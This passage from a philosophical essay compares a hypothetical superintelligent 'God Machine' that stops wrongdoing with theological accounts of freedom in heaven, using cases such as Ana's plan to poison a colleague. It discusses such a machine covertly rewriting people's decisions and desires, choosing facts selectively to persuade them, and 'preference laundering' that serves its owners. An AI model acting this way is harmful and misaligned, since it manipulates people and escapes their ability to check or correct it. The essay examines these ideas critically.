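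She could also reverse the argument. If she is sure that the machine would make people unfree, and sees no relevant difference between them and the blessed, she should conclude that the blessed are unfree too. So the argument is mainly a challenge to Christians who object to the machine simply because it would make wrongdoing impossible, and who therefore need a different objection. For everyone else, the debate about heaven is useful mostly because it describes several ways of preventing wrongdoing that leave people with different amounts of freedom.

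### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a self-improving computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. It ignores small wrongs, such as minor lies, and intervenes only to prevent grave ones, such as murder and rape. A man about to commit murder changes his mind and believes he did so on his own. Savulescu and Persson accept that he is not free to murder. But the law already forbids murder, and they think sparing the victims outweighs whatever freedom he loses.

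They were replying to the bioethicist John Harris. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that doing good has to be a choice, which requires the freedom to fall, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He adds that God could have made us unable to fall, but then we would not have been free.

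If Harris is right, the blessed cannot be both free and unable to sin. But the line he quotes from Milton is about people before the Fall, and Augustine thought the blessed would have a better freedom than Adam's. To rule this out, Harris would have to show that Adam's freedom is the only kind, and the line does not show that.

*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, connects his position with the free will defence. If the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to justify the evil that results, one might expect it to be bad for anyone to take it away. Christians who use the free will defence therefore have a reason to reject the machine, whatever they believe about heaven.

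Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, think the freedom to commit an atrocity has almost no value compared with the harm to the victim. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes how a couple abused their small daughter and then asks why anyone should need to know good and evil "when it costs so much". Persson and Savulescu also wonder why people who are comfortable with a God who reads every mind should object to a machine that does the same and, unlike God, stops the torture of children.

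This compares the machine with God as Christians think he acts on earth, where he permits grave wrongs. In heaven, on some accounts, he prevents them. I know of no one who has compared rule by a superintelligence with God's treatment of the blessed, so the comparison that follows is my own. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar 2024) compares the powers of a superintelligence with those of God one by one, and *The God Machine* (Pastwa 2025) connects Savulescu's thought experiment with the idea of AI as a kind of technological transcendence, but both are about how people might come to regard such a machine.

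### Ana and her rival

Ana and Marta work in the same laboratory, and both want to run it. When Ana learns that Marta will get the job, she decides to poison Marta's coffee. A superintelligence could stop her in several ways. It could let her decide and then freeze her hand over the cup. It could act a little earlier, so that she thinks about poison but drops the idea before deciding. Or it could foresee the danger months ahead and arrange for Marta to get a better job in another city.

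| What the machine stops | Ana's intention | Her guilt | Her deliberation | Praise for not killing Marta | Nearest account of heaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Complete | The same as if she had fired a gun that jammed | Complete | None | Ockham's God, who withholds his cooperation |
| The decision | She has the wish but never forms the intention | For what she wished, but not for deciding to kill | Her own until the machine intervenes | None, because she did not change her own mind | Scotus's God, who blocks the use of the power to sin |
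| The opportunity | Never arises | None for the murder | Complete, but she never considers murder | None | God's use of middle knowledge to arrange people's circumstances |

When the machine freezes Ana's hand, it acts like Ockham's God in the story of the furnace. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that people who lose only their freedom of action may keep their immoral motives. Ana has even decided to kill. On the Christian view, that decision is already a sin, so she can still sin, and the machine has only made her sin harmless to Marta. To make her like the blessed, it would have to prevent the decision as well.

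The argument from heaven therefore doesn't apply to Ana here, but she may not need it. She can still choose between good and evil, and has lost only the power to carry out an evil choice. That is a loss of freedom, but the same one she would suffer if a colleague knocked the cup out of her hand.

Ana would probably lose more if she knew about the machine. People cannot intend to do what they are sure is impossible. A man who knows he can't fly by flapping his arms may wish he could, but he can't plan to do it. Once everyone knew the machine always stopped poisoners, Ana could wish Marta dead but could not decide to poison her. Reliably blocking people's acts would therefore also prevent many of their decisions, even if the machine never interfered with anybody's thoughts.

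Preventing the decision directly is close to what Savulescu and Persson's machine does, and to what Scotus's God does to the blessed. To see how this affects praise, suppose that Bruno, another colleague, also thinks of poisoning Marta but rejects the idea because it would be monstrous. The machine would have stopped him if he had been about to decide to poison her, but it did not have to intervene.

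Persson and Savulescu think Bruno deserves praise. Using a similar example, based on a paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they argue that a person's responsibility depends on what actually led to the decision. Bruno decided for the same reasons as someone no machine was watching. Harris objects that such a person is like a man in a room he doesn't know is locked, who is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that the man stays freely if he wants to stay and never tries the door.

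Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with cases in which people seem to lose something without noticing. Officials might cancel your passport, and you might never find out because you never try to travel. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and someone might secretly replace the pills with sugar. Harris thinks these patients would have lost a freedom even if they never reached for the pills.

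I think both sides are right, because they are discussing different things. Bruno freely rejects murder and deserves credit for it, but he has also lost a power, like the traveller with the cancelled passport. The same could be true of the blessed. If they never begin to choose evil, God never has to block them, and they could freely refrain from sin even though they cannot sin. Kittle thought that people who identify free will with having a choice could not say this. Someone who accepts Persson and Savulescu's view of Bruno can say it, but only by giving up that idea of free will.

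Ana's case is different because the machine does intervene. It changes her mind, but the change may feel to her exactly as Bruno's felt to him, and she may even be proud of it. In Savulescu and Persson's story, people know that the machine exists but not how often it acts, so nobody living under it, including Bruno, could be certain of deserving credit for their own second thoughts.

The machine's timing also matters. Persson and Savulescu say it acts when someone is about to decide on a terrible act, or immediately after the decision. If it waits until Ana has decided, she is guilty of deciding to kill, even if she forgets the decision a second later. If it acts beforehand, it has to know what she is going to decide. Libertarians think nothing settles a free choice in advance, so they should expect the machine to sometimes stop people who would have decided against the act. God would not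 make this mistake if he has middle knowledge.

*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible, given what philosophers believe about how desires and beliefs lead to intentions. One difficulty is that a removed intention could return. Ana wants to kill Marta out of ambition and hatred. If the machine removed only the intention, those motives would presumably produce it again within minutes. The machine would have to either keep intervening or change what Ana wants by weakening her ambition and hatred.

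Finding Marta a job in another city is the gentlest method for Ana. It is like Smith's wife guarding him from temptation, and it extends what we already do when we make pharmacists lock up poisons. Ana makes all her own choices and may never learn that she was capable of murder. But the machine has greatly influenced the course of her life, and of Marta's, although Marta has done nothing wrong.

A God with middle knowledge could let the two women go on working together and make sure that Ana met temptation only when she would freely resist it. A machine could try to do the same, but it would have to rely on predictions. If eight billion people each faced one such temptation a year, and the machine was wrong one time in a million, there would still be 8,000 murders a year. That is far fewer than today, but murder would still be possible.

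### How the machine differs from heaven

The blessed do not want to sin, at least on Aquinas's account and on Pawl and Timpe's. Ana does want to kill Marta, and a machine that freezes her hand or blocks her decision thwarts that desire. If the blessed are free because they wholeheartedly want what they do, the machine does not give Ana that kind of freedom. Persson and Savulescu do not claim that it would make her a better person. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they say that interventions like the God Machine undermine freedom and so are not moral enhancements in their sense.

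But most people have no wish to poison anybody. Under a machine that prevented only murder, they would be unable to do something they never wanted to do, much like the blessed. They may not have come to lack the wish to kill through their own choices, but the machine would not have given them a desire or frustrated one.

This changes if the machine prevents lesser wrongs. The blessed cannot commit any sin, including envy and unkind remarks, and almost everyone on earth is sometimes envious or unkind. To make us impeccable by blocking alone, a superintelligence would have to intervene in nearly everyone's life many times a day. The more completely it prevented wrongdoing, the more people would be in Ana's position, wanting to do things it would not let them do.

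The machine also lacks the authority that Scotus attributes to God, who is prior to a person's will because he causes it. It neither created Ana's will nor sustains it. If anything, human wills are prior to the machine, since people built it. Scotus thought that even a person's own habits would enslave her if they controlled her will, so he should say the same of a machine that fixed Ana's will.

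If Hagedorn is right about the man tied to the chair, it makes no difference who does the restraining. The machine is then no worse than God in this respect, but only because both take away a freedom. So Scotus's account doesn't help the machine's defender, whether or not Hagedorn's objection succeeds.

Harclay's account might help more, because in his heaven the blessed ask God to hold them to the good. Savulescu and Persson, who also use the story of Ulysses, suggest that the God Machine might not undermine the autonomy of people who chose to join. In his reply, *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow agrees that people may sometimes increase their autonomy by altering their own motives. Ana might have joined when she was twenty and had no enemies. But Savulescu and Persson admit that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, and would connect them to the machine anyway to protect everyone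 else.

The machine may be justified in restraining people to protect others, but it still makes them less free. A doctor may be right to isolate a patient with a dangerous infection, but the patient is not free to leave. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, the philosopher DeGrazia accepts such a loss of freedom and warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". Someone who agrees with him can support the machine while admitting that it makes people less free, so they don't need the argument from heaven.

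Sparrow thinks people would lose much more freedom than Savulescu and Persson suppose. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master lets him live as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Since the God Machine could control any of our motives, Sparrow concludes that it would take away our freedom altogether, even when it did nothing. Persson and Savulescu think comparisons with slavery are exaggerated. They compare the machine to the laws of a decent state, which limit people's freedom without enslaving them, although they grant that the machine goes further because people can break laws.

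The comparison with law works only if something limits the machine as courts and elections limit a government. People would have little reason to feel like slaves to a device that could only stop poisonings, but they would have much more reason if a superintelligence could rewrite any thought.

Christians believe that God cannot do wrong, whereas Pettit's kind master could turn cruel. This difference may explain how the blessed can be free even if Sparrow is right, although God could interfere with anything they do. If it is what makes living under God's power safe, then a ruler's inability to do wrong matters more than his subjects', and nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine would have it.

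Heaven and the machine also differ in timing. On Sennett's account, and on Pawl and Timpe's, the blessed lose the power to sin after using their freedom to form their characters. People born under the machine would never have the power to commit the wrongs it prevents. Harris objects that nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion, and that nobody could learn enough from committing a murder to make it worthwhile.

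This is a good answer for a machine that prevents only atrocities, because few people become kind by deciding not to kill. Ana could still form most of her character by choosing whether to be fair to Marta at work. The answer fails for a machine that prevents every wrong, because the people living under it would be more like the blessed who died in infancy.

### When the machine is mistaken

In heaven, God prevents only sin, because God is never wrong about what counts as sin. A machine prevents whatever it classifies as wrong, so if it mistakenly classifies an act as wrong, people lose the power to do something harmless, or even something they ought to do.

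In the 2012 story, the God Machine stops only acts that would have led to prison. That rule could still block good acts. Under a law that the United States passed in 1850, people could go to prison for helping slaves escape. Suppose a farmer at that time was about to hide a fugitive in his barn. A God Machine following the rule would have made him change his mind and send her away, and he would have believed that the decision was his own.

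Anselm thought that freedom is only the power to keep one's will upright. On that view, Ana would lose no freedom if she lost the power to will a murder. But even on that view the farmer has lost some, because his will was upright and the machine stopped him from acting on it and made him abandon it. People who think that the power to do wrong is no part of freedom have the least reason to object to a machine that is always right, but they should be especially worried about one that makes mistakes.

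In *Moral Blindness*, Harris imagines a machine that makes a terrible mistake. It concludes that people fall into temptation because of what they see, so it makes all future children blind. The children would never know what they had lost. Harris argues that a machine capable of preventing wrongdoing would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow the programme its designers gave it.

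Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review what the machine prevents. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, would be on a permanent black list, and others on a permanent white list of acts that the machine must allow. The machine would stop members of the assembly if they were about to move any of these acts off its list. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that democracies make mistakes too, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

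Permanent lists would protect people from a future Hitler, but they would also lock in the mistakes of whoever wrote them. If the lists had been written in 1700 and slave-owning had been on the white list, no assembly could ever have abolished slavery, or even decided to try. Persson and Savulescu's own examples of black-listed acts are much safer, because it is very hard to imagine discovering that torturing innocent people against their will is acceptable.

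Bad laws sometimes change because people break them. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Her arrest led to a boycott that helped end segregation on the city's buses. A machine that enforced the seating rules would have made her stand up or stopped her from deciding to stay seated, so there would have been no arrest and no boycott.

A machine that blocks decisions also leaves people no chance to argue. Sparrow contrasts this with moral education, in which the teacher must be ready to give reasons and the pupil may change the teacher's mind. A superintelligence could presumably explain why it had stopped someone and might even listen to her reply. But if it intervened without her noticing, as the God Machine does, she would not know there was anything to dispute.

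People might also get worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise*, warns that if computer systems spare people moral thinking, their "moral muscles" may waste away until they can no longer question their own practices. A machine that blocked only murder would leave people plenty of moral thinking to do, but if it blocked every wrong, they might assume that anything they were able to do was right.

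A superintelligence might still make fewer moral mistakes than we do, since it would know far more about the consequences of our actions and need not share our prejudices. But a being can know a great deal without being good, as Christians who believe that some angels fell should agree. Uyar says that a superintelligence would not inherently have moral authority but that people might come to treat it as infallible, as they already trust a calculator to multiply large numbers. We can check a calculator's answer on paper, but we have no comparable way to check a moral verdict. If a superintelligence disagreed with us about what was wrong, we might not be able to tell which of us was mistaken.

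The safest machine would therefore prevent only a few acts that almost everyone agrees are terrible. It would restrict most people very little, but it would be very unlike heaven. Ana could not poison Marta, but she could still envy her, lie about her to their employer and enjoy watching her lose her job.

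## A superintelligence that changes what people want

To make Ana more like the blessed, a superintelligence would have to change what she wants. Suppose it did, and she no longer envies Marta, is pleased that Marta got the job, and finds the idea of poisoning anyone repugnant. The superintelligence doesn't need to freeze her hand or interrupt her decisions, because she never thinks of reaching for the poison.

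Persson and Savulescu have proposed improving people's moral emotions biochemically. Theo-Puzzles' *Is Moral Bioenhancement Permissible on Luther’s View of Sin and Redemption?* (2021) points out that their proposal, though secular, closely resembles the Christian story of sin, salvation and sanctification (the process by which God makes people holy). The verdicts on Ana below are again my inferences from what philosophers and theologians wrote about God and the blessed.

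### Showing Ana the truth

Aquinas held that the blessed cannot sin because they see God. A machine might similarly try to improve Ana by helping her see things as they are. It could tell her that Marta has twice defended her to the director, and describe what the murder would do to Marta's parents. It could use the records of thousands of similar careers to show her that running the laboratory would probably not make her happier. If Ana then gave up her plan, she would have changed her mind for good reasons, and almost everyone would say she did so freely.

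But Ana might not give it up, because she could believe everything the machine told her and still want the job. Aquinas thinks that people who see God have nothing to gain by sinning, because God satisfies their every desire. A machine that only informed people would not do that, so it would prevent many wrongs without making any of them impossible.

The machine could be more effective if it chose its facts carefully. Many things are true of Marta, including that she once took credit for Ana's work, and a superintelligence could probably predict which would soften Ana and which would enrage her. Wording can matter too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived it, but not when told how many died, although the odds were the same. They conclude that AI systems will inevitably influence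 what people want, so designers should try to govern that influence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One test is whether Ana would still be persuaded if she knew how the machine had chosen what to tell her. If she found out it had left out the stolen credit, she might reasonably feel tricked, even though everything it told her was true. On the traditional view, God doesn't have to be selective about what he tells the blessed, because no truth about him would turn them away.

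### Installing new desires

Suppose instead that the machine alters Ana's brain while she sleeps. She goes to bed hating Marta and wakes up fond of her, though she has learned nothing new about Marta.

So for Sennett, Ana's kindness is no freer than the contentment of the citizens in *Brave New World*. Sennett reports that Kane calls this sort of power "covert, non-constraining control". Kane's main example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which planners shape what a community's residents want and then let them do as they like. Kane grants that the residents have a kind of freedom, but not the kind that would make them ultimately responsible for what they do. The same seems true of Ana. Nobody is stopping her from doing what she wants, but she deserves little credit for bringing Marta a harmless cup of coffee.

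Compatibilists may agree. As Sennett describes their view, a determined act is free only if there is no coercion, artificial manipulation or other interference with the person's normal way of making decisions. The machine interfered during the night, but by morning Ana is making decisions in the normal way again, from the character she now has. Compatibilists have to say whether the interference still makes her unfree. If it doesn't, a brainwashed Luther would have been free as well. If it does, they have to consider how people acquired their characters, as Sennett does, though they need not require undetermined choices.

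Ana's approval isn't enough to make the change in her feelings acceptable, because a machine that can make her fond of Marta can also make her glad about it. Kittle's Robyn, who runs from rabbits, at least wishes that she could lose her fear, whereas Ana is delighted with her new feelings. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions on acceptable influence is that the person can endorse what has happened to her, judging by the preferences she ends up with. This condition would rule out changes that people come to regret, but not Ana's. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation.

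Judging the change by Ana's earlier preferences would be no better, since she wanted Marta dead and would have refused. Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may do only what is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in question. They object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. In Ana's case, the rule would forbid improving her, because the change is worse than doing nothing by the preferences she had while planning the murder.

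It also matters who chooses the new desires. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems that learn a person's preferences might gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the person comes to want what serves the system's objectives. A machine that removed Ana's hatred could also make her trust the company that runs it, and she would think the trust was her own. Christians, by contrast, don't believe God gains anything by changing people.

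Even so, installing a desire in someone doesn't have to make her permanently unfree. Hartman argues that people can act freely from characters they are not responsible for, as long as they still have real choices. Even on his cooperative model, God changes part of a person's character by himself when she converts, and she works on the rest with his help. So if the machine removed only Ana's hatred and left her able to be kind or unkind in other ways, she could gradually make her improved character her own. If it made her perfect overnight, she would have no chance to do this.

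### Finishing what she began

Suppose Ana has spent ten years trying to overcome her envy. She has apologised to people she snubbed, and once turned down a prize she thought a colleague deserved. She is much less envious than she was at twenty, but Marta's promotion has made her envious again. If the machine removes the envy she has left, it completes her character much as Sennett thinks God completes people's characters at death.

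The machine would first have to know what Ana had begun. Kanwal and Tran describe people's preferences as layered, with momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is and general values, any of which can conflict. They suggest that when a goal undermines a deeper commitment, the goal may have to change. Ana has worked as hard at becoming the best chemist of her generation as at being fair. The advice is good if her deeper commitment is to fairness, but it might make her more ruthless if that commitment is to being the best.

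The machine would presumably refuse to make her more ruthless. It would then be choosing which of her projects to finish, and that choice would not come from her. Someone who had only ever tried to be ruthless would have no project that the machine would finish, so it could improve him only by giving him desires he had never worked towards.

| Account | Ana gives up her plan after seeing the truth | The machine installs her new desires | The machine finishes her character |
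|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas, in the broad sense of freedom | Free | Free, because she acts from her own will | Free |
| Scotus | Free | Not free, if the desires are strong enough to control her will | Not free, for the same reason |
| Sennett | Free | Not free | Free, if her own choices began the work |
| Kittle | Free, because she could still have chosen murder | Not free in avoiding murder | Not free in avoiding murder, but she deserves some credit |
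| Compatibilists who consider only her present character | Free | Free | Free |
| Compatibilists who rule out manipulation | Free, unless the machine chose its facts manipulatively | Not free | Probably free |

### Asking to be changed

Suppose instead that Ana herself, at twenty and before she meets Marta, asks the superintelligence to make her unable ever to want to kill anyone. Harclay's blessed make a similar request of God. But God holds their wills in place, whereas the superintelligence would change Ana's desires, so she would have no desire to kill that she had to resist.

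Like someone who freely takes Hartman's virtue pill, Ana deserves some credit for what she becomes, but only if her request was free. This is hard to guarantee, because a superintelligence that can change her desires can probably also talk her into asking. If it picked the arguments most likely to work on her, her request would itself be a product of its influence, and tracing her later kindness back to that request would not show that she was free.

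She might try to protect herself by talking to people who had already made the request. But if the machine had also made them glad of the change, they would all recommend it, whatever it had done to them. She would do better to ask friends who knew them before the change.

Ana might also want to be able to withdraw her request. Murder would then still be possible, as sin would be for Harclay's blessed. She has no wish to be able to kill, so it may seem that she would never withdraw it. If Timpe is right that a free choice needs a motivating reason, her right to withdraw would be useless to her unless she had some other reason to use it.

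But she could have an innocent reason to go back. She might suspect that the machine had made her too timid and want to think about it with her original mind, or she might miss who she was. Going back would still make her able to do wrong again. So if people can really withdraw their request, wrongdoing becomes rare but not impossible. If one person in a hundred withdrew, and those people were as violent as the average person is now, murders would fall by about 99 per cent.

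Kittle thought that the blessed don't need the power to change their minds. Ana does need it, because the machine may have made a mistake or its owners may have had their own purposes. An irrevocable request is therefore much riskier to make to a machine than to God. People who insist on being able to withdraw their request will not be impeccable.

The machine could reduce this problem by restoring Ana's original desires for one week every ten years and asking her again whether she wants them changed. During that week it would block any serious harm she tried to do, so Marta would be safe. Ana would remember living with both sets of desires. But it isn't obvious that her answer that week should be final. She might refuse to be changed again because the hatred she had asked the machine to remove had returned.

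### Losing the vote

Suppose that the change follows a referendum. Ana votes for it and Bruno votes against it, 60 per cent of voters are in favour, and the machine changes everyone. The next day, neither Ana nor Bruno can commit murder, and they are equally pleased about it. On accounts that consider people's history, they are still in different positions, because Ana agreed to the change and Bruno didn't. But her agreement counts for less than a personal request, since the machine would have changed her even if she hadn't voted.

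Perhaps Bruno consented to the result by taking part. Voters generally accept that they will have to go along with the majority if they lose, for example by paying a tax they opposed. But they can go on thinking that the tax is unjust and campaign to abolish it. Even Kittle's voters, who elect a government for life, can go on disliking it. If Bruno loses the vote, he may stop objecting to the change. He would then say that the majority had been right, but this would be no evidence that it was.

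The majority has a strong claim to protection from murderers, but protecting them doesn't require Bruno to share their desires. The machine could let everyone choose between having their desires changed and keeping them while it blocked any attempt at murder. Marta would be equally safe either way. Concern for victims can therefore justify blocking Bruno's acts, but not changing what he wants against his will. Someone who wanted to impose the change would need a further argument, perhaps that Bruno himself would be better off. Aquinas would have some sympathy with this argument, since he thinks a firmer will makes a good act better, but Bruno had heard the argument and rejected it.

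### Ana's granddaughter

Ana's granddaughter Clara is born forty years after the referendum. The machine has shaped her desires since infancy, and she has never wanted to hurt anyone. Ana and Bruno spent years choosing between right and wrong before the change, but Clara has never made such a choice.

If freedom depends on history, as Sennett thinks, none of Clara's kind acts is free, and Ana's vote can't change that. Clara is in the same position as people in a world that begins in heaven. Ana and Clara could be equally patient with the same difficult uncle, but only Ana would be patient freely.

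All children get their first characters from other people. Ana's mother taught her to share before she was old enough to object, but Ana could later choose not to share. Clara can't go against what the machine has taught her. If Hartman is right that people can act freely from characters they did not choose, Clara's problem is that her character leaves her no choice between right and wrong.

The machine does leave Clara some choices. Pawl, Timpe and Kittle could all say that she freely decides whether to become a vet or a cellist. Hartman briefly considers people created by God with very good characters who can choose between better and worse options, none of them wrong. He finds it intuitive that they would deserve praise for choosing the better option, but thinks the praise would be slight and they would have "precious little scope" for shaping themselves. If the machine has made Clara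 perfect, Hartman's argument implies that she lacks even this, because a perfect person must choose the best option she knows of.

The theologian Randal Rauser gives another reason to think that Clara has missed something. In *does heaven lose morally significant freedom and is that a problem* (2021), he argues that there is intrinsic value in having a moral history through which one's good character was formed, and he uses this to explain why God did not begin with heaven. Clara has a good character without such a history. But Ana's history includes a plan to kill Marta, and it is hard to see why Clara should wish for one like it. Even if there is value in having struggled and improved, Clara can reasonably be glad that nobody had to be in danger for her to become good.

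Compatibilism allows a more favorable view of Clara. Cowan could say that she is as responsible for her choices as a perfectly holy Adam and Eve would have been. But he is discussing character that comes from God. A compatibilist could agree with him and still object to a machine whose owners designed Clara for their own convenience.

Some compatibilists rule out interference with a person's normal way of making decisions, a rule that protects the first generation under the machine better than the ones that follow. They can say that the machine interfered with Ana, because she had a way of making decisions before it changed her, but Clara has never had any other way. They could reply that "normal" means normal for human beings, but after a century of the machine, Clara's way would be normal for human beings.

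Defenders of the historical view have tried to accommodate people who die before they can make moral choices. Hartman reports Timpe's suggestion that these people might develop in limbo, where they would have many chances to accept or resist God's grace. The machine could give Clara a similar opportunity by leaving her desires alone while she grew up.

### A formative period

Suppose the machine doesn't touch children's desires and offers to change people's desires only when they are adults. Clara could then choose between right and wrong, and her later character would be partly her own work. But some of her choices would hurt other people, so it matters which wrongs the machine leaves possible.

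The superintelligence should not leave murder possible. If Ana had killed Marta when they were twenty-two, Marta would have lost everything, including the chance to go on forming her own character. Even someone who values self-formation above all else has a reason to prevent that. The wrongs it does allow should be ones that victims can usually recover from, such as lies, broken promises and petty theft. These are probably enough to learn from, as Persson and Savulescu argued. A girl who learns not to humiliate a classmate is acquiring the concern for others that makes murder unthinkable.

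It is hard to predict which wrongs people will recover from, because a rumour that one boy laughs off may make another afraid to go to school. The machine could judge each case separately and stop only the remarks that would do lasting damage. But once Clara realised this, she could tell herself that anything it let her say must be fairly harmless, and she would have less reason to be careful.

Suppose that Clara torments a boy, Tomas, for two years, and is later so ashamed that she becomes unusually gentle. In *The realm of enhanced agency*, Hoque (2025) writes that many philosophers think God may let innocent people suffer only if they themselves benefit from the good for which he permits it. Clara and her future friends benefit from her gentleness, but Tomas may not, since he may never see her again.

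A defender of the formative period can answer that Tomas benefits from the arrangement overall, because he too has years to form his own character, and his classmates' kindness to him is their own. This is a good answer if the harm is small and everyone bears a similar share of it. But bullies often pick on the same few children, who may lose far more from the arrangement than they gain. Hoque thinks theists have to rely on a good afterlife to make up for the evils of earth. A machine cannot offer Tomas heaven, so it has less justification than God for letting him suffer.

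The machine could spare Tomas by letting Clara decide to hurt him and then blocking the act. She would have made a real choice and could be ashamed of it. But this works only if she doesn't know about the machine, because people cannot intend what they are sure is impossible. Everyone would have to deceive her throughout her childhood.

It would be fairer to let Tomas, or his parents, ask the machine to shield him. If only a few families asked, the others could continue on terms they had accepted. If nearly all asked, children would have hardly anyone to be unkind to, and the formative period would effectively be over. Their requests would also show that most people did not think the period was worth what their children suffered.

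How long the period should last depends on the same conflict. If Hartman is right that people are freer the more they have shaped their own characters, the period should be long, but potential victims have a reason to want it short. A fixed age for ending it would be crude, since some people's characters are settled at eighteen and others' are still changing at forty. The machine could let everyone decide when to ask for the change, but people who enjoyed hurting others would probably put it off longest. It could block more of those people's wrongs each year without changing their desires.

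People may also need some moral practice after they have changed. Delacroix worries that people's moral muscles will waste away, and proposes that decision-support systems should regularly jolt them out of their "moral torpor". A superintelligence might do this by presenting Clara with hard cases and arguing against its own verdicts. The blessed don't need such exercises if they see God and cannot be mistaken about what is good. Clara might need them all her life, because even if she were perfectly willing to do right, the machine could have taught her that something wrong was right.
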